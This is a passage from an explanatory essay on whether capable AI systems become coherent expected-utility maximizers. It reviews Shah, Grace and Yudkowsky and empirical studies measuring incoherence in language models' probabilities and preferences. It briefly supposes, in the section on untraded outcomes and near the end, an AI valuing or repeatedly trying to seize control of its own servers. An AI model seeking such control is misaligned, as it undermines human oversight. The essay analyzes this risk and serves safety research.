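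A small δ is compatible with violations that look serious. Suppose someone makes both of the choices in Allais's example, and their utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 are 0, 33/34 and 1. The two options in each pair then have exactly the same expected utility, so an error of any size above zero can produce both choices. To show that someone is far from maximizing expected utility, an experimenter would have to measure how strongly they prefer the options they choose.

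### Outcomes the agent never trades

The proof requires δ to be small for every lottery, including lotteries over outcomes that no one has offered the agent. Testers would normally see only everyday choices. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake when trading among three everyday outcomes, which it values at 0, 0.4 and 1. It might value control of the servers it runs on at either 1,000 or −1,000. Its everyday trades would be the same in both cases, and no trader could exploit it through them. But if someone offered it a 1% chance of control in place of the outcome worth 1, it would accept in the first case and refuse in the second.

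Everyday choices that slightly change the probability of control could reveal how the agent values control, but its ordinary errors would hide this. If a choice changes that probability by one in a million and the agent's errors can be worth 0.01, its choices need not reflect the value it places on control unless that value is above 10,000 or below −10,000. If there are several such outcomes, the agent's preferences among them could even be cyclic, and it would lose nothing until someone could offer it all of them.

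Assumptions about the utility function can narrow this gap. If an agent's utility function for money is increasing and concave, with a value of 0.95 at $90 and 1 at $100, then each dollar beyond $100 adds at most 0.005. The utility of $1,000 must therefore be between 1 and 5.5, even if the agent has never handled more than $100. This works because small and large sums lie on a single scale and the function has a known shape, whereas no comparable scale connects groceries to control of a server.

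### Every policy maximizes something

Without assumptions of this kind, even complete knowledge of an agent's behavior doesn't limit what it might be maximizing. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a construction that works for any policy. Let h be the whole history of the world so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

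The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximizer of this function. (The construction needs a small change if the process can end, because the robot might then gain by deviating once to keep running. Setting the utility to 0 forever after the first deviation solves this.)

The same move removes every inconsistency described so far. If bread in week 1 and bread in week 2 are different goods, the shopper's purchases don't conflict. The job candidate who pays the dean $60 to end up with his original contract may like histories in which he does that. No history happens twice, so an agent's choices between histories can't contradict each other.

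As a result, every agent "nearly maximizes a utility function," with a shortfall of zero, unless we restrict which utility functions count. Afriat's index and Echenique and colleagues' measure are informative because they do this: the first requires one function of apples and bread to cover both weeks, and the second requires one function of money. If we required a function of world states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time, the candidate's $60 would simply be a loss. Shah objects that such functions can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system would have one.

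*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but replies that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Another reply is that an AI system that developers score on results would lose points by making pointless circular trades, so training would tend to remove a preference for histories full of them. This is a good reason to expect goals in systems trained that way, but it depends on the training, and the theorem adds little to it. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents, but he argues that we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence and the axioms alone.

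### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out. In her view, an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and it isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that favors this sequence. But if the program just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. The program then has a reason to change, if it can notice the problem. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and competing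 programs that don't waste money have an advantage.

Grace expects changes that make an agent's preferences more coherent to also make it more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It would then waste less and pursue much the same aims more effectively.

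She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The gym example also suggests that the pressure depends on scale. One copy of the program wastes $52 a year, so a $500 repair would take almost ten years to pay for itself, but with 10,000 copies running it would take less than a day. Smaller inconsistencies waste less money, so the reason to remove them shrinks as an agent becomes more coherent.

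In the comments on Grace's LessWrong post, Shah largely agreed with her that agents that already care about outcomes to some extent have a reason to pursue them more consistently. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything, and questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things. Grace suspected that the pressure toward coherence vanishes for agents with no goals at all. She couldn't say whether it becomes strong as soon as an agent has weak goals or only when the agent is already close to maximally goal-directed. Her later summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, describes some pressure toward coherence in agents that start out with some goal-directedness, and Shah approved it.

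Richard Ngo raised the more basic objection that Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, but nobody can yet say what those are in a real system without referring to its behavior. Once they are defined by behavior, Shah's construction applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, which are clearly related to real health but would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should allocate care using something like health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it could help with allocating care but said it wouldn't help with understanding how a liver works.

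Even if we could measure coherence inside an agent, we wouldn't know how much would make the agent dangerous. Suppose an agent spends 60% of its effort pursuing some outcome and 40% working against it. It makes a fifth of the progress that a fully consistent agent would make with the same resources. With a hundred times the resources, it would make twenty times as much progress as a consistent agent with the original amount, so an incoherent agent with enough resources could still do great harm.

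## Measured incoherence and whether it falls as models improve

An inconsistent agent can still do harm, but some researchers expect highly capable agents to show little noticeable inconsistency. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this view in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the website Arbital. He accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, but he claims that people watching a sufficiently optimized agent will be unable to predict any large incoherence in its behavior.

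### How optimization might remove incoherence

Yudkowsky starts from the link between incoherence and avoidable loss, which he illustrates with a version of Allais's example. Someone holds gamble A, a 10% chance of $1 million, and pays a penny to swap it for gamble B, a 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the result, and both gambles pay nothing unless the first die shows a 9. If it does, A becomes a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million. Like most people, the holder now prefers the certain prize and pays another penny to swap back. Whatever the dice show, they end up with what A would have paid, minus one or two cents.

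Much like Grace, Yudkowsky expects the agent, its programmers or its training to remove losses like this if the optimization is strong and general and a better alternative is easy to find. He adds that if people can predict an incoherence with their limited computing power, a more capable agent can find it too, so only subtle kinds should remain. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher probability to the theorem together with a lemma that helps prove it, because the lemma brought the proof to mind.

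As with Grace's gym program, the pressure to become coherent weakens once the loss from an incoherence is smaller than the effort of fixing it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes an exception for incoherence that does the agent no damage, but he expects any predictable violation large enough for people to care about to be worth removing. But people may care about an inconsistency for reasons unrelated to the agent's losses. If a model values human lives differently depending on the wording of the question, that matters a great deal to people but may do the model no harm.

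The process also has to encounter the loss. KataGo's blunders were failures of skill, not coherence, but they show that people can predict large errors that a far stronger player's training missed. Yudkowsky accepts that training could overlook some form of incoherence, but adds that the agent's efforts to improve itself would have to overlook it too.

### Coherence of stated probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the coherence of models' beliefs, or at least of the probabilities they state. Each of the 100 cases was one stock on one date between August and December 2025. The model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's possible returns fell into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible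 nor certain. The model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

Andrews and Sarkar then treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest sure profit per unit staked, which is also Dragonevskiy's measure of exploitability. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a trader who buys a third of a share in each narrow range and sells a third of a share in the wide one makes a sure profit of 0.011.

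The most closely studied model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The mean sure profit available from its answers was 0.21% of the stake. The profit was at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.5% in 15, and at least 1% in 6. Rounding the answers could account for a profit of at most 0.005%, and random variation explains little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

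This was the lowest mean of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. The highest was about 20%, for Mistral Small 3.2. Some newer and more capable models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in between, so coherence on this test did not improve with every release.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings by coherence and by the mean squared error of their probabilities. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster that always gave each range a probability of 1/4 would be perfectly coherent, but its error would be 0.214 whatever happened, nearly as high as the worst model's.

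Part of the correlation follows mathematically, because moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their squared error. If a model's sure profit is 0.2, at least one of its 14 probabilities must change by 0.2 or more to make the set coherent. Its avoidable error is therefore at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the most and least accurate models. Some models' training data may also have included the period's stock returns, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

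Coherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the probabilities. When GPT-OSS-120B estimated all 14 in one answer, the sure profit available from betting against its estimates fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Irrelevant notes, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, often raised this profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. Adding events that linked two stocks or several days also raised it.

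Most of this incoherence could therefore be removed easily, yet training did not remove it. This is probably because nobody bets against a model's probabilities during training, so the model isn't penalized for contradictions between separate sessions. Yudkowsky's argument would apply better to an agent that traded on its own estimates and kept the profits.

Dragonevskiy argues that larger models alone will not solve the problem of incoherence, because ordinary training rewards imitating many writers who disagree. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and write formally 80% of the time, while the other half deny it and write informally 80% of the time. More data brings a model closer to a perfect imitator, which gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader can buy a share in the claim at 0.2 after an informal question,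 sell one at 0.8 after a formal question, and make 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that bets exploiting the models' inconsistency across question formats and negations could guarantee profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked, with the largest at 7 billion. Training against an adversary that looked for such bets reduced the profits a hundredfold for negations, but half the runs produced uninformative answers until he added a penalty for poor calibration. Even then, the 7-billion-parameter model combined near-zero incoherence with near-total confidence on most questions, a failure that measuring coherence alone would have missed.

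### Preference cycles in more capable models

The evidence of improvement is stronger for preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the stated preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model saw two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and had to answer "A" or "B". If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, less than 1% did.

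Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation, and found that these utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also gave each lottery a value closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

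Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend in choices that had consequences. Each of the 20 models picked one of two tasks and then had to start doing it. Cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as the models' scores on a general capability index rose, from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4. The study seems to come closer than any other from 2026 to measuring coherence across model generations, but it compares models by capability score and doesn't follow one family from release to release.

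Fewer cycles need not mean more consistent preferences, because an agent with a consistent ranking can produce cycles by chance. Suppose a model ranks three tasks consistently but picks the better of two neighboring tasks only 60% of the time. Under the statistical model that Wang and colleagues use, it picks the best over the worst 69% of the time. If researchers compare each pair once, they will see a cycle in about 22% of such sets, but only about 0.5% if the model picks the better neighbor 95% of the time. The ranking is equally consistent in both cases, so some of the measured improvement could come from larger models being more decisive. Repeating each comparison reduces this effect.

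### Preferences that change with the prompt

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a model's choice of a single token always fits a utility model. Before choosing, a language model gives every possible token i a score uᵢ, and then picks it with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. An agent that added random noise of a particular shape to each option's utility, then took the highest total, would choose with exactly the same probabilities. The scores can therefore serve as utilities.

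This works for any scores, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences, much as Shah's construction doesn't show that a twitching robot has goals. The test is whether the scores stay consistent when the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster checked this by offering 12 models pairs of investments with different expected returns and risks.

All 12 models preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But nine had a very strong bias toward one label when the two investments were identical. Adding a third investment, worse than both others, also changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developers, on scales where 1 is perfect.

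| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated alike | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

The larger models had no more cycles than the smaller ones, but adding a worse third option changed their odds of choosing between the other two by more. A score of 0.301 means the odds changed by a factor of about 5.6. A change of that size in favor of the less popular option could raise its share of the choices from 25% to 65%, so a seller could profit by adding a product that nobody would want.

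Decisiveness complicates this comparison too, because the larger Llama and Qwen models respond more strongly to every difference between investments, which magnifies any bias. The third option's effect was roughly equivalent to 4 percentage points of expected return for the smaller Llama model and 3 for the larger one, 2.5 for both Qwen models, 2 for GPT-4o mini and 4.5 for GPT-4o. These pairs show no clear trend with size. Buchanan and Foster also did not let the models reason before answering, so the results describe immediate responses.

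The task a model is given also affects its measured preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with five models, telling them that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes held, but the rates at which they would exchange one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had tested translations, rewordings and unrelated added text, but not a change of task.

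Shifts like these could create a money pump even if a model's preferences had no cycles within any one task. Suppose a model values one unit of X at 2.47 units of Y when it writes news articles, but at one unit of Y when it writes Reddit posts. A trader could sell it a unit of X for 2.47 units of Y during the first task, buy the X back for one unit of Y during the second, and keep 1.47 units of Y.

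Trhlik and colleagues also had the models rank countries on questions such as which has the better vibes. For each model, they made 60 comparisons of rankings between tasks. The rankings differed significantly in 15 of these for Llama 3.1 8B and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and shifts are easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently within each task. The shifts may also partly reflect a model's predictions of what a typical Reddit user would write.

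Another criticism concerns the forced choice between two answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models rated lives in different countries about equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Without the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared, as in Mazeika and colleagues' results. A steady lean is arguably still a preference, because an indifferent model would choose each answer half the time. But a lean that disappears when a model can answer "neutral" is weak support for the claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

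Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. If a model estimates that one flight is worth $60 more to a traveler than a second, and that the second is worth $40 more than a third, it should estimate that the first is worth $100 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a similar test for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, which checks whether one set of dollar values can reproduce all of a model's average answers about another person's preferences.

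Even consistent stated preferences may have little effect on behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven recent models, but these preferences did not work as incentives in the behavioral experiments. If a model won't give anything up for what it prefers, we can't tell much about how it will act from whether its preferences contain cycles.

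### Errors in longer tasks

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that a single goal describes their behavior less well. In his survey, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are impressions, and observers have more opportunities to notice a conflict in the behavior of an intelligent person or a large organization because it does more kinds of things.

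Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes are nearly all inconsistent.

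This measure reflects how consistent outcomes are, which is closer to coherence of long-run action than to coherence of beliefs or preferences. It can also rise simply because a model improves. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks by which tests the model's code passed. The table shows the calculation for a single test.

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
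|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing, so it rises when a model goes from usually failing to usually passing, even though the model makes fewer errors. Over many tests, the measure can instead fall as a model improves, if the remaining errors are mostly on tests the model never passes.

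The most informative comparison holds performance roughly constant. Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same task into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts had similar average scores but substantially higher error-incoherence, on both science questions and programming tasks. Across all their experiments, which included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

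Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In small models trained to copy the steps of an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

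Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to about 0.009 and error-incoherence to about 9%. Developers can average answers to questions but rarely actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo and repeat them. Without error correction, variance tends to build up during a task, as it does for an imitating agent that never recovers from its mistakes.

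Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with known correct answers and from models released by 2025. It is also weak evidence about an agent that pursues one goal by different routes. If an agent tried to gain control of its servers in every attempt but used a different method each time, its code would pass different tests each time, and the measure would count much of that difference as incoherence.

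The result also depends on developers having trained the model toward the right objective. Hägele and colleagues believe this was true of their tasks. They worry that if the objective were wrong, increasing capability would remove the random errors and leave consistent errors.
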